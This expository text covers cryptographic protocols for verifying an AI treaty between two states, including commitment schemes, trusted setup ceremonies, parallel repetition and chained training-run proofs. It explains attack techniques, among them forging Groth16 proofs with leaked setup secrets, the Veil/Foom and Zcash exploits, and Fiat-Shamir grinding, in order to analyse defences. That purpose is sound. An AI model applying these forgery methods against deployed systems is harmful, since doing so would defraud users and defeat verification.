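Suppose such a protocol exists. The environment picks a secret bit and follows the honest committer's program, while a dishonest committer only relays the messages. In the ideal version, the simulator has to give the referee a bit before the opening. Because the environment will later open the commitment and compare the bits, the simulator must be able to work out the right bit from the messages alone, without rewinding.

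If the simulator can do that, so can a dishonest receiver. State A could run the simulator's program, feed it State B's messages, and read State B's secret before the opening. The protocol would therefore not be hiding, so it could not be secure.

To avoid the contradiction, the simulator needs some power that real participants lack. Canetti and Fischlin provide it through a *common reference string*, a kind of trusted setup. In one of their schemes, the string contains an encryption key and two functions, $f_0$ and $f_1$, for which it is infeasible to find inputs $u$ and $v$ with $f_0(u) = f_1(v)$. To commit to a bit $b$, State B picks a random $u$ and sends $f_b(u)$ with two ciphertexts. One encrypts $u$ and State B's name, and the other is a dummy. To open the commitment, State B reveals $b$, $u$ and the random numbers it used to encrypt $u$ and its name.

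State A can forward all of this, but the opened ciphertext will contain State B's name. The encryption method also prevents an attacker from turning a ciphertext into one for a related message, so State A can't change the name as it could in Pedersen's scheme. This scheme needs more commitments than Pedersen's because it commits to one bit at a time, so a figure below a million takes 20.

In the security proof, the simulator generates the string and keeps the secrets used to create it. These let it decrypt an attacker's commitments and open its own as either 0 or 1. A real organisation that kept those secrets could do the same, and Canetti and Fischlin accept that their scheme requires full trust in whoever generates the string. They mention an alternative that uses outside servers to help with the protocol and requires a majority of them to be honest.

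*Adaptive Hardness and Composable Security in the Plain Model from Standard Assumptions* (Canetti, Lin and Pass) needs no trusted infrastructure except authenticated communication, but it uses a weaker definition of security. The definition lets the simulator do more computation than a real attacker could, so it rules out fewer attacks. If two states only want to stop each other from copying declarations within one protocol, a non-malleable commitment to the declared figure and the state's name may be enough, and it needs no trusted string.

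### Objections to the framework

A common objection is that the framework is too complicated to use reliably. Canetti revised the original paper 15 times up to February 2020, and he warns in the latest version that many important details have changed. Patrignani, Wahby and Künnemann (2019), in *Universal Composability is Secure Compilation*, call the complexity of the proofs a major hurdle to adoption, and note that even digital signatures and symmetric encryption took years and several failed attempts. Canetti acknowledges that simplicity, expressive power and faithfulness to real attacks often conflict, and offers a simpler model for systems whose members and connections are fixed in advance. This simpler model might suit a treaty with a fixed list of data centres better than it suits the internet.

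Patrignani and colleagues hope to make the proofs easier by borrowing from research on compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine code. A compiler is secure, in the sense they use, if hostile machine code can do nothing to the compiled program that hostile source code could not have done to the original. This matches Canetti's definition part by part:

| Universal composability | In the exchange of declarations | Secure compilation |
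|---|---|---|
| Ideal functionality | The referee | Source program |
| Protocol | The commitment scheme | Compiled program |
| Adversary | State A, copying messages | Hostile machine code |
| Simulator | An attacker who can only use the referee | Hostile source code |
| Environment | Everything else the states run | Record of the program's behaviour |

Later work proved the two definitions equivalent, but only when the real and ideal versions behave identically. Almost no practical protocol meets this condition, because an attacker with unlimited computing power could usually break it by trying every key. *Computationally Bounded Robust Compilation and Universally Composable Security* (Künnemann, Patrignani and Cecchetti, 2024) extends the result to attackers with limited computing power. The paper then applies it to WireGuard, a protocol for virtual private networks, using software to prove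 parts of it secure.

A protocol's description may also leave out leaks from the hardware. Suppose State B's computer leaks $r$ through its power consumption while it computes a Pedersen commitment $C$. State A can then subtract $rG_2$ from $C$ and try every figure below a million until one fits. Canetti points out that an analyst can add such leaks to the description as information that a machine gives the adversary. The framework can therefore express side channels, but the theorem covers only the leaks that somebody thought to include.

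The referee's instructions may also be wrong. *How to Break and Repair a Universally Composable Signature Functionality* (Backes and Hofheinz, 2004) describes such an error in the instructions for signatures, a much simpler task than verifying a training run. The referee for zero-knowledge proofs checks only that the prover has data satisfying the stated relation. If State A submits last year's training run and the relation does not mention dates or chips, the referee will accept it, and so will a protocol that imitates the referee perfectly.

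Many cryptographers use *game-based* proofs instead. These define security as a specific contest, such as trying to forge a signature after seeing others, and show that an efficient attacker almost never wins. They tend to be simpler, and the contest can include overlapping sessions of the same protocol, as it does in the proof for mBCJ. But the proof doesn't cover uses of the protocol that the contest left out.

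Canetti illustrates this with a protocol in which two parties agree on a secret key, with an added instruction that a party replies "yes" to any message containing the correct key and "no" to anything else. On its own, this instruction doesn't help an attacker who can't guess the key. But suppose the parties use the key $k$ to encrypt a single word, "accept" or "reject", by sending $k \oplus \text{word}$, where $\oplus$ is bitwise XOR, so applying the same string twice cancels it out. An attacker can XOR the ciphertext with "accept" and send back the result, which equals $k$ only if the word was "accept", so the reply reveals the word. Some prominent game-based definitions of key agreement allowed this flaw. Canetti's definition excludes it because the environment sees the agreed key and can send it to a party, and a simulator that doesn't know the key can't tell when to answer "yes".

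*Constructive cryptography* keeps the simulator but describes each protocol as building a stronger resource from weaker ones. Encryption, for example, turns an authenticated channel and a shared secret key into a secret channel. The security statement lists every resource the protocol uses, which makes a setup assumption harder to overlook, but someone still has to decide whether the real channel is authenticated and the real key is secret.

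### What a proof would tell State B

If the declaration protocol UC-realises the commitment referee, State B can safely run it alongside attestations, log signatures and protocols that nobody has designed yet. Except with negligible probability, State A's figure will be fixed once State A commits and will be independent of State B's. This holds only if the hardness assumptions are true, the software matches the protocol, and the setup is honest. In a survey of setup assumptions, Canetti writes that the guarantee is only as meaningful as the setup is reasonable.

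State B would also need a numerical error probability for the 256-bit keys in a particular chip. "Negligible" only describes how the error probability behaves as keys grow. To get that number, an engineer has to work through the proof and calculate the loss at each step, including the factor of $t$ for the number of sessions.

The proof would not show State B whether State A has 400,000 chips, since the commitment referee accepts any figure. To verify the training run, the designers would need a referee that sees which chips did the work and when. Cryptography alone can't provide one, so their protocol would have to assume that each chip signs only what it has run. Composition would still let them analyse the rest of the system on that assumption. But if State A extracts a chip's signing key, the assumption is false for that chip, and State B can no longer rely on the proof, even if every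 step in it is correct.

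## Using one trusted setup for many proofs

State B's assurance depends on a trustworthy setup as well as trustworthy chips. In the training example, all 1,000 segment proofs might use one set of public parameters, and unrelated protocols might use it too. An error in the setup would then affect all of these proofs, and an attacker might also use one proof to build another.

### The secret behind the parameters

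Whoever generates a common reference string usually starts from secret random numbers. As with the string for commitments, anyone who keeps these numbers can do everything the simulator can, which here includes forging proofs of false statements. Engineers call the numbers "toxic waste".

Groth16 shows how such a forgery works. It is the most widely deployed system for very short proofs, according to Baghery, Kohlweiss and colleagues, in *Another Look at Extraction and Randomization of Groth’s zk-SNARK*. A proof consists of three group elements, which hide numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ in the way that $xG$ hides $x$. The parameters hide four more numbers, $\alpha$, $\beta$, $\gamma$ and $\delta$, and anyone can compute the element that hides $v$ from the statement and the parameters. Using a pairing, the verifier checks, without learning any of these numbers, that

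$$ab = \alpha\beta + v\gamma + c\delta .$$

An honest prover calculates the three proof elements from its data. A forger can instead copy the elements for $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from the parameters and use them as $a$ and $b$, which reduces the verifier's check to $v\gamma + c\delta = 0$. If the forger knows the ratio $t = \delta/\gamma$, it can set $c = -v/t$, and the proof passes for any statement, true or false. Finding $t$ from the published elements requires solving a discrete logarithm problem.

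### A ceremony between rivals

A group can generate the parameters together so that no member learns the secrets. *The First ZK Exploits Happened, and They Weren't What We Expected*, by the security firm zkSecurity, describes the two phases of such a ceremony for Groth16. Phase 1 produces parameters that many programs can share, and phase 2 adapts them to one *circuit*, a program written as a set of equations. In phase 2, each participant multiplies $\delta$ by a secret random number and passes on the result. With three participants, $t = k_1k_2k_3$. A forger needs all three numbers, so everyone is protected if even one participant deletes theirs. Phase 1 also needs only one honest participant.

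This suits rival states. State B can contribute to both phases, check that the final parameters include its contributions, and destroy its secrets. State A then can't forge proofs even if all the other participants work for it. State A should take part too, since the standard definition of zero knowledge assumes honestly generated parameters. State B's main remaining worry is that State A might have bugged the computer it used in the ceremony. A third state that joins the agreement later has to trust one of the original participants or ask for new parameters, which would give it no assurance about proofs that State A has already made.

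With Groth16, the states would have to repeat phase 2 whenever the training program changed. Other systems, such as PLONK, have a *universal* setup, which works for every program up to a certain size. The states could then rely on one ceremony for years, but a leaked secret would compromise the proofs for every program. STARKs, another family of proofs, need no trusted setup (OtterSec, 2026), but they are much larger.

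### A skipped step and a published leftover

In early 2026, hackers used forged proofs to take funds from two cryptocurrency services, Veil and Foom, whose developers had never run phase 2. Veil offered private withdrawals, and Foom was a lottery. Both used snarkjs, a program that gives $\gamma$ and $\delta$ the same placeholder value until someone contributes to phase 2. That made $t = 1$, so anyone could forge a proof by setting $c = -v$. An attacker made 29 false withdrawals from Veil in one transaction and took its entire balance of 2.9 ether. At Foom, hackers trying to protect the funds removed almost all of them before attackers could. zkSecurity puts the amount at about \$1.4 million, while Rekt's *Default Settings* (2026) gives \$2.26 million. Foom also blamed the missing step in its own analysis, according to Rekt's *The Unfinished Proof*.

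zkSecurity calls these the first known exploits of live zero-knowledge circuits, and admits that its own audits often leave out deployment. The analysis company Dedaub then scanned several blockchains and found no other affected Groth16 verifier with significant recent activity or funds. Such a scan looks for equal values of $\gamma$ and $\delta$. It would not detect a ceremony in which State A was the only participant, because the values would differ and State A would know $t$.

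A ceremony can also fail when everyone follows the instructions. The cryptocurrency Zcash launched in 2016 with BCTV14, a proof system from a 2014 paper. According to Zcash's developer, Electric Coin Company (2019), the paper's setup procedure mistakenly produced extra elements that honest provers never use. A cheating prover could use them to get around a consistency check and turn a proof of one statement into an accepted proof of another. In Zcash, this would have allowed unlimited counterfeiting.

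The parameter files that Zcash users downloaded left these elements out, but the company had also published a transcript of the ceremony that included them. A forger could therefore have used the transcript even if every participant had destroyed their secrets.

Ariel Gabizon, a cryptographer at the company, noticed the error on 1 March 2018 while preparing a conference talk (Hackett, 2019, *Zcash Discloses Vulnerability That Could Have Allowed ‘Infinite Counterfeit’ Cryptocurrency*). The company took down the transcript and claimed to have deleted it by accident. Only four people there knew the truth until 28 October 2018, when a planned upgrade moved Zcash to Groth16 with new parameters. By then the flaw had been in Zcash for about two years. The company disclosed it in February 2019 as CVE-2019-7167.

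BCTV14 never had its own security proof and relied mainly on its similarity to an earlier scheme. An expert review in 2015 found a different mistake in the paper but missed this one, and the company also missed it when trying to write a proof. The company found no evidence of counterfeiting. One of its tests checked whether the recorded balance of the private pool stayed above zero, but that test would miss any counterfeiting too small to empty the pool. zkSecurity says nobody knows whether anyone exploited the flaw.

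### Proofs made from other proofs

Even with a perfect ceremony, ordinary soundness covers only attackers who have nothing but the public parameters. Real attackers can also see other people's proofs, which contain elements the attackers could not have made themselves.

Groth16 proofs are *malleable*. Anyone can take a valid proof, multiply $a$ by a random number and divide $b$ by the same number. The product $ab$ stays the same, so the new proof passes the check although it looks unrelated to the old one. Sui's *On the Malleability of Groth16 Proofs* points out that this does no harm if State B only wants to know whether the statement is true. But if State B keeps a list of accepted proofs to stop State A from claiming credit for the same segment twice, State A could alter an old proof in this way and submit it again. State B should list the statements instead, and each statement should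 identify the run and the segment.

One trusted setup can serve many proofs only if attackers can't adapt a proof to a different statement. Cryptographers test this by giving the attacker as many simulated proofs as it requests, including proofs of false statements. Simulated proofs look like real ones, so the test covers anything the attacker might learn from honest provers. A system is *simulation-sound* if the attacker still can't prove a new false statement. It is *simulation-extractable* if an algorithm, called the extractor, can also recover the data that make a new statement true from an attacker that proves it. This is the weak version of the property, and the strong version also covers new proofs of old statements.

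Baghery and colleagues proved that Groth16 has the weak version. An attacker can scramble one existing proof, but can't combine several or change the statement a proof proves. The theorem assumes that attackers build new group elements only by combining ones they have seen, and that the circuit meets an algebraic condition on its public inputs. *Making Groth's zk-SNARK Simulation Extractable in the Random Oracle Model* (Bowe and Gabizon, 2018) presents a variant that also prevents scrambling. Its proofs have five group elements instead of three, and its security proof treats a hash as a random function.

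Universal composability (UC) is a stricter requirement because a UC simulator has to recover the data from the proof alone, while the extractor for Groth16 needs access to the attacker's program. Baghery and colleagues meet this requirement by attaching a copy of the data, encrypted with a public key from the setup. For a training run of a model with 13 billion parameters, the encrypted copy of the weights would take up at least 26 gigabytes, at two bytes per weight. Anyone who kept the decryption key from the setup could also read State A's weights, so State A would need an honest ceremony as much as State B does.

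### Sharing by design

The composition theorem assumes that each session has its own keys and setup. *Joint state composition theorems for public-key encryption and digital signature functionalities* (2020) notes that this assumption, taken literally, would require a new signing key for every session. It would also require a new reference string for every proof.

*Universal Composition with Joint State* (Canetti and Rabin, 2003) gives a way around this. Let $F$ be the referee for one session, and let $\hat F$ be a referee that runs many copies of $F$, each with its own identifier. Suppose a protocol $\hat\rho$ UC-realises $\hat F$, perhaps with a single key for all the copies. Then any larger protocol designed for independent copies of $F$ can use one session of $\hat\rho$ in place of them all, and no efficient environment can tell the difference. The proof first redirects every call meant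 for a copy of $F$ to $\hat F$, which only changes the labels on messages. It then uses the ordinary composition theorem to replace $\hat F$ with $\hat\rho$.

For signatures, $\hat\rho$ only has to add the session identifier that stopped the treacherous lieutenant. In session $i$, the signer signs the pair $(i, m)$ instead of the message $m$, so one key can serve every session. The theorem extends this protection to larger protocols, but it requires the parties to agree on identifiers before a session starts. *Composition Theorems Without Pre-Established Session Identifiers* (Kuesters and Tuengerthal, 2011) points out that real protocols typically don't do this in the required form.

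Reference strings are harder to share. Two parties can make a fresh one by tossing coins. The first commits to a random string $r_1$, the second sends a random string $r_2$, the first opens its commitment, and both use $r_1 \oplus r_2$ as the new string. All the commitments can rely on one original string. Canetti and Rabin proved that the parties can't avoid some interaction of this kind. If the original string has $t$ bits and one party sends only $u$ bits, then once the other parties' random choices are fixed, the result can take at most $2^{t+u}$ values. It therefore can't pass for a random string of more than $t+u$ bits.

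Coin tossing would make non-interactive proofs interactive again. It also produces uniformly random strings, whereas Groth16 needs parameters with a particular structure. A proof system designed to use one string many times would suit the training example better, and Canetti and Rabin cite a non-interactive one.

### Sharing with everyone

Canetti and Rabin's theorem covers only protocols designed to share a setup. But once a reference string is public, anyone can use it in another protocol, even one designed to interfere with the others. *Universally Composable Security with Global Setup* (Canetti, Dodis and colleagues, 2007) therefore lets the environment read the string directly, so the simulator can no longer invent a string whose secrets it knows.

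No two-party protocol can realise the commitment referee with only a public string of this kind. The argument against protocols with no setup still works, because the simulator again has no special secret. The result applies to any setup that only publishes information, even a public random function.

The older definition doesn't cover deniability. With an ideal referee, State B can't prove to a third state that State A took part in a session, because State B could have made up the record. But if the proof uses a public string whose secrets nobody knows, State B couldn't have made up the record, so it is evidence that State A took part. States that want to show proofs to an international body might welcome this, but a state that agreed only to bilateral checks might object. Canetti and colleagues also warn of a risk to soundness, since some proofs that meet the older definition may not stop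 a cheat who chooses a false statement after seeing the string.

They offer two setups that avoid the impossibility result. In one, each party registers a public key with an authority, which makes sure the party has access to the matching secret key. In the other, called an *augmented* reference string, the authority publishes a string and gives a personal secret key to any party that asks, though honest parties never do. The simulator can collect the keys of dishonest parties, which give it no power over honest ones. A ceremony that publishes parameters and then ends can't replace this authority, because someone has to answer requests for keys. But a commitment stays secure even if the authority's master secret leaks later. Badertscher, Canetti and colleagues (2020) later showed how to analyse global setups within the original UC framework.

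### The chip maker's key as a shared setup

A chip maker's root key certifies chips for every customer and protocol, so it is a global setup too. *Formal Abstractions for Attested Execution Secure Processors* (Pass, Shi and Tramèr, 2017) gave the first formal definition of such chips in the global-setup model, as *Glass-Vault* (Martinico, Abadi and colleagues, 2022) notes. In the 2017 definition, the owner gives the chip a program and an input. The chip runs the program where the owner can't interfere, then signs the program together with its output.

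Chips like this can do things that cryptography alone cannot, such as running a program that keeps data from earlier runs while hiding its code and data from the chip's owner. Two parties that both have such chips can compute any function of their secret inputs with UC security. For example, State A could supply its model's weights and State B its secret test questions, and both would learn only the model's score.

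Pass and colleagues proved that this is impossible in general if only one party has a chip and there is no other setup. The treaty could easily be in this position, with State A running the data centre and State B owning no chip that both states trust. The result surprised them, because an attested chip looks like a trusted referee. One difficulty is that a simulator can't change the chip's signed messages without the signing key. Their protocol for two chips avoids this problem with a backdoor in the program that only the simulator can use.

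When only one party has a chip, the protocol adds an augmented reference string. The program on the chip then has a backdoor that reveals a party's inputs to anyone who presents that party's personal key. Honest parties never collect their keys, so nobody should be able to use the backdoor against them. But if the authority that issues the keys secretly gave State A State B's key, State A could make its own chip reveal State B's test questions.

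Trusted clocks also help make a computation *fair*, meaning that neither party can take the result and leave the other without it. Two chips with trusted clocks can compute any function fairly. A single chip can't do this for every function, even with a clock, but it is enough for a fair coin toss, which the states could use to choose which segments State B re-runs.

Pass and colleagues don't claim that any existing chip meets their definition. They consider a weaker chip that leaks the program's secrets to its owner, and show that UC-secure commitments and zero-knowledge proofs are still possible with it. This could be enough for State A's proofs about its own weights, since the chip would leak State A's data only to State A. But the signing keys still have to stay secret, and anyone who stole the manufacturer's root key could certify fake chips for every protocol that relies on that key.

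## When repeating a check makes cheating harder

In Canetti and Fischlin's zero-knowledge proof, a prover that knows no route through the network passes State B's coin-toss check half the time, so a single pass is weak evidence. But if State B runs the proof 40 times in a row, such a prover passes every run with probability $2^{-40}$, or about one in a trillion.

That figure comes from multiplying 40 probabilities, which is valid only if a cheating State A has at most a one-half chance of passing each run, whatever happened in earlier runs. State B therefore has to toss a new, unpredictable coin each time, and State A must learn nothing in one run that helps it in later ones. State B also has to count every run. If State A can blame each failure on a network fault and start that run again, it needs only about 80 attempts to collect 40 passes.

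*Parallel Repetition of Computationally Sound Protocols Revisited* (Pietrzak and Wikström, 2010) describes a protocol in which the verifier holds a secret bit and accepts if the prover sends the same bit. A guess is right half the time, and a right guess works in every run, so a prover that guesses once and repeats its answer passes all 40 runs half the time. The paper also recounts an older example from other researchers, in which the verifier knows the prime factors of a large number. The verifier tosses a coin, reveals the factors on heads, and accepts if the prover can name them. When 40 copies run at once, a single head lets the prover pass all of them, so repetition makes cheating easier.

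### Forty copies at once

Running 40 copies in parallel takes no more rounds of messages than running one, but State A sees the challenges in every copy before it answers any of them. Seeing them together doesn't help State A cheat in interactive proofs in the strict sense, which are sound even against unlimited computing power. If one copy has soundness error $\varepsilon$, $k$ parallel copies have error $\varepsilon^k$.

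To see why, let $v(h)$ be the prover's best chance of passing after a partial conversation $h$. It is an average over the possible next messages when the verifier speaks next, and the maximum over them when the prover does. With two copies, the best chance of passing both is $v(h_1)v(h_2)$. This holds at the end of the conversations because the verifier uses separate coins to judge each copy. If it holds at one step, it also holds one step earlier, because the average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages, and a prover maximises the product of two chances by maximising each one. Working back to the start gives $\varepsilon^2$.

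This reasoning assumes that the prover has unlimited computing power, so it can always find its best move and work out for itself anything that another copy might help it compute. If the prover's power is limited, a message in one copy may help it in another.

### The 1997 counterexample

Cryptographers seem to have taken for granted that parallel repetition also works for arguments, which are sound only against provers with limited computing power. In 1997 Bellare, Impagliazzo and Naor, in *Does parallel repetition reduce the error in computationally sound protocols?*, showed that it can fail completely. Haitner (2009) explained the idea using locked safes. With commitments, the protocol has four messages:

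1. The verifier commits to a random bit $b$.
2. The prover sends a commitment of its own, which may not be an exact copy.
3. The verifier opens its commitment.
4. The prover opens its commitment and passes if it contains the same bit.

If the commitments are non-malleable, the prover's bit can't depend on $b$, so a cheating prover passes half the time. Suppose two copies run in parallel, and the verifier commits to $b_1$ in copy 1 and $b_2$ in copy 2. The cheating prover answers copy 1 with the verifier's commitment from copy 2, and copy 2 with the one from copy 1. When the verifier opens both, the prover learns what it needs to open its own. It passes both copies if $b_1 = b_2$ and fails both otherwise, so the error is still one half rather than one quarter.

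A cheating prover can beat 40 parallel copies of a longer version of the protocol. In each copy, the prover must send 39 commitments whose bits XOR to $b$. The cheating prover answers each copy with the verifier's commitments from the other 39, and passes every copy if the XOR of the verifier's 40 bits is 0, which happens half the time. Sequential repetition would stop this, because the prover would need commitments that the verifier had not yet sent.

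An honest prover needs a reliable way to pass, so the full construction lets the prover either play this game or prove the statement. Nobody would design a treaty protocol this way, but Pietrzak and Wikström showed that the failure can occur even when the protocol isn't tailored to a known number of copies. Under standard kinds of cryptographic assumption, they built a single eight-round argument with error $3/4$ whose error remains at least $1/17$ when any polynomial number of copies run in parallel.

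The paper also gives a more natural example, in which the verifier holds a secret decryption key. The verifier sends an encrypted random bit, decrypts one other ciphertext of the prover's choice, and then asks for the bit. Each sequential repetition halves the chance that a cheating prover passes. But if two copies run in parallel, the prover can ask each copy to decrypt the other's challenge, and pass almost every time. An inspector who uses one key to answer questions in several open sessions could be fooled in the same way.

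### Arguments that are safe to repeat

To prove that repetition makes cheating harder, cryptographers show how to turn a prover that beats $k$ copies of a verifier too often into one that beats a single verifier too often. This second prover puts the real verifier in one of the $k$ places and simulates the other verifiers itself. Before each answer, it tries many possible continuations, and it goes on only if the $k$-copy prover is still likely to win.

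This requires a way to sample what the real verifier might do next. In a *public-coin* protocol the verifier sends only random numbers, so anyone can sample its next message. Håstad, Pass, Pietrzak and Wikström proved that the error of public-coin arguments falls exponentially under parallel repetition, and Bellare and colleagues had already proved this for arguments with at most three messages. Sumcheck is public-coin, so State B could safely repeat it in parallel with a live verifier. The 1997 protocol is not public-coin, because its verifier's third message depends on a hidden bit.

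Haitner's *A Parallel Repetition Theorem for Any Interactive Argument* repairs the remaining cases by changing the verifier. In a protocol with $m$ rounds, the verifier stops and accepts after each round with probability $1/(2m)$. This makes a single copy weaker. With ten rounds, the verifier reaches the end about 60% of the time, so a cheat that used to pass half the time may now pass about 70% of the time. But parallel repetition then reduces the error for any argument, although more slowly than $\varepsilon^k$. The single-copy cheat in Haitner's proof can consider the case where the real verifier stops after the current round, which leaves no future messages to sample. In the 1997 protocol, a verifier that stops early never opens its commitment, so the prover can't open the one it copied into the other session.

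Chung and Liu proposed encrypting the verifier's messages with homomorphic encryption, which lets an honest prover compute its reply without decrypting them. Encrypting a zero is then enough to sample the verifier's next message, because a prover can't tell the difference. Brakerski, Huang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Tight Post-Quantum Parallel Repetition for Private-Coin Arguments* that $k$ copies of such a protocol have error at most $\varepsilon^k$ plus a negligible amount, even if the cheat has a quantum computer. The drawback for State A is the extra computation that encrypted data requires.

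### Two provers in separate rooms

In some protocols, a verifier questions two provers that can't communicate with each other. Raz proved that parallel repetition with $k$ copies reduces the error of such a protocol from $\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon^{\alpha k}$, where $\alpha$ is a constant between 0 and 1 that depends on the protocol. If $\varepsilon$ is one half and $\alpha$ is $1/20$, reducing the error to $2^{-40}$ takes 800 copies, instead of the 40 needed if $\alpha$ were 1.

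The rate is slower because each prover sees its own questions in every copy, but never the other prover's. Suppose the verifier sends each prover a random bit, and both must name the same prover and the bit that prover received. They win half the time, since one of them always has to guess. With two copies, they can agree to act as if the first prover's bit in copy 1 equals the second prover's bit in copy 2. Both name the first prover in copy 1 and the second prover in copy 2. The first prover gives its copy 1 bit in both answers, and the second gives its copy 2 bit in both. If those two bits are equal they win both copies, and otherwise they lose both, so the error stays at one half. Unlimited computing power wouldn't help either prover find out what the other was asked. Pietrzak and Wikström note that $\alpha$ shrinks as the protocol's messages get longer, and that this is unavoidable in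 general.

### Repetition without a live verifier

A treaty would probably use non-interactive proofs, and the Fiat–Shamir transform lets a cheater retry in private. Attema, Fehr and Klooß (2023), in *Fiat-Shamir Transformation of Multi-Round Interactive Proofs (Extended Version)*, point out that a cheater can then attack sequential repetitions one at a time. Suppose a hash replaces each of State B's 40 coin tosses. State A prepares the first run for heads and computes the hash. If the result is tails, it changes a trivial detail and hashes again. This takes two tries on average, and State A keeps each run it has passed while it works on the next. It therefore needs only about 80 hashes to pass a test that a cheater facing a live verifier would pass once in a trillion attempts.

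If the 40 copies run in parallel, one hash sets all 40 coins, and State A has to guess all of them at once. This takes about $2^{40}$ hashes, which is still feasible on ordinary hardware, so a designer would need many more copies.

Parallel repetition is less effective when each copy contains several challenges. Let $Q$ be the number of hashes a cheat can compute and $\mu$ the number of challenges in each copy. In general, the transform can multiply the soundness error by roughly $Q^\mu$. Attema and colleagues proved that the factor is only $Q+1$ for a single run of a *special-sound* protocol, meaning one where anybody who collects enough accepted conversations with different challenges can calculate the prover's secret data. Many modern proof systems have this property. But for $t$ parallel copies of a typical special-sound protocol, each with error $\kappa$, they found an attack that succeeds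 with probability of about

$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{Q^{\mu}\,\kappa^{t}}{\mu^{\mu+t}}$$

when $t$ is at least $\mu$. The cheat doesn't try to win every copy in the same round. It wins some copies at the first challenge, keeps them, and works on the others at the next challenge.

Take a protocol with two challenges, the first with 31 possible values and the second with two. A cheat passes one copy if it guesses either challenge, which happens with probability $16/31$. For 135 copies with a live verifier, the error is $(16/31)^{135}$, or about $2^{-129}$. Without a live verifier, the cheat can divide the work:

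| Stage | What the cheat must guess | Expected hashes |
|---|---|---|
| First challenge | At least 41 of the 135 copies | About $2^{92}$ |
| Second challenge | All of the remaining 94 copies | $2^{94}$ |

The total is a little over $2^{94}$ hashes, tens of billions of times fewer than $2^{129}$. Raising the total back to $2^{128}$ takes 184 copies, which makes the proof more than a third larger.

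Daniel Kales and Greg Zaverucha used this strategy against MQDSS, a signature scheme with the same pattern of challenges. *From 5-pass MQ-based identification to MQ-based signatures* (Chen, Hülsing and colleagues, 2016) had presented MQDSS with a security proof and concrete parameters. The attack works without solving the mathematical problem behind the scheme, and using more copies restores the scheme's security.

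Sumcheck has the same weakness if a designer repeats it to compensate for a small number system. The earlier example with 64-bit numbers has an error of about $2^{-58}$ for one run, and about $2^{-116}$ for two parallel runs with a live verifier. Without a live verifier, State A can keep trying until it gets lucky in one copy in an early round, then do the same for the other copy in a later round. Each search takes at most about $2^{63}$ tries, so the second copy at most roughly doubles the work. A single run with 128-bit numbers would be much harder to cheat, because each search would take about $2^{127}$ tries.

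### State B's random samples

Repeating a check is efficient only when each check has a reasonable chance of catching the cheat. Suppose State B checks a training run by re-running randomly chosen segments, and State A has falsified 100 of the 1,000 segments. If State B re-runs 50 different segments, it has about a 0.45% chance of missing all the false ones. If State A has falsified only one segment, State B would have to re-run 950 to cut its chance of missing the false one to 5%.

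These figures hold only if State B chooses segments at random after State A has committed to every checkpoint. If State A can predict the choice, it can falsify only segments that State B will not re-run. If the states instead select the 50 segments by hashing the commitments, State A could change one random number in one commitment and hash again until the selection missed all 100 false segments, which would take about 220 tries on average. State B can prevent these retries by contributing a fresh random number once the commitments are in the log.

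Re-running an honest segment may also produce a mismatch, since different chips can round numbers differently. If State B tolerates up to two mismatches among its 50 samples to allow for this, its chance of accepting the run with 100 false segments rises from 0.45% to about 11%.

Random selection does not make the re-runs independent. If State B performs all 50 on one cluster that State A has compromised, they can all pass even if State A cheated. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, say that this kind of checking would probably need separate trusted clusters. They also list detecting code and data designed to fool partial re-execution as an open problem. Such tricks also undermine independence, because one that works on one segment may well work on all the others.

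Let $p$ be the probability that some shared cause makes every re-run pass, and let $q$ be the chance that the samples miss all the false segments when there is no such cause. State B then accepts the false run with probability

$$p + (1-p)q .$$

If $p$ is 1% and State B re-runs 50 segments, the total is about 1.4%. Re-running 500 makes $q$ negligible but leaves the total at 1%. Pietrzak and Wikström illustrate this with a verifier that accepts whenever a public parameter has a certain value, so repeating the check with the same parameter doesn't reduce the error. They therefore state the error for a fixed parameter and separately require that bad parameters be rare.

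State B could reduce $p$ by re-running some segments on a second cluster with independently written software. That would not expose a run from last year that State A has declared as new, because all 1,000 of its segments would pass an honest re-run.

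## Chaining proofs over a long training run

Re-running samples is a poor way to find one false segment among 1,000. Cryptographic proofs can cover every segment, but State A can't realistically produce a single proof of the whole run, because a prover has to account for every intermediate value in the computation. Xia and colleagues report that for one step of light fine-tuning on a 7-billion-parameter model, the prover allocates about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, and fits on an 80-gigabyte processor only by working through the model one layer at a time. A single proof of a million such steps would need nearly three million terabytes in total, and State B would receive nothing until the 60 days were over. State A therefore has to prove the run in pieces and connect the proofs.

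### One proof per segment

The simplest method is to make 1,000 separate proofs. If each has a soundness error of $2^{-40}$ with a live verifier, the chance that State B accepts at least one false segment is at most

$$1000 \times 2^{-40} \approx 2^{-30},$$

or about one in a billion. Non-interactive proofs need a much smaller error because State A can retry in private. If each attempt succeeds with probability $2^{-128}$, then $Q$ attempts succeed with probability of at most $Q \times 2^{-128}$, however State A divides them among the segments.

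This sum covers only the statements that State A proves. Each proof covers the training segment between two committed checkpoints. State B must also check that the first proof starts from the declared initial weights, that each later proof starts from the checkpoint commitment where the previous one ended, and that every proof uses the declared program and the right batches of data. If State B checked only that each proof was valid, State A could submit 1,000 valid proofs about unrelated models.

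A checkpoint also has to contain everything the next segment depends on, which is more than the weights. Most training programs use an optimiser that keeps running averages of earlier updates. If the commitments leave these out, State A can substitute different averages at every join and steer the model, while the segments on both sides still pass. Re-running can have the same gap. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a committee re-run randomly chosen intervals of up to 2,000 steps, starting each from stored weights and a stored optimiser state. The scheme adds 14.3% to the computation and caught every attack tested, but the paper excludes attacks that directly target the optimiser state.

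Separate proofs would suit State B quite well. If each proof is 5 megabytes and takes 0.2 seconds to check, all 1,000 fit in 5 gigabytes and State B can check them in under four minutes. State A can also produce them in parallel. Chaining them into one proof matters more if State A has to prove every step separately, or if many other parties will check the result.

### A proof that checks the previous proof

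A recursive proof replaces the 1,000 proofs with one. Goldwasser and Kalai (2026), in *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation*, trace the idea to Paul Valiant's work in 2008, which Bitansky, Canetti, Chiesa and Tromer developed further in 2013. In the training example, it would work like this:

1. State A proves that the program leads from $c_0$ to $c_1$. Call this proof $\pi_1$.
2. State A then proves that it knows a valid proof for the step from $c_0$ to $c_1$, and that the program leads from $c_1$ to $c_2$. This is $\pi_2$.
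3. State A continues in the same way until $\pi_{1000}$, which covers the whole run.

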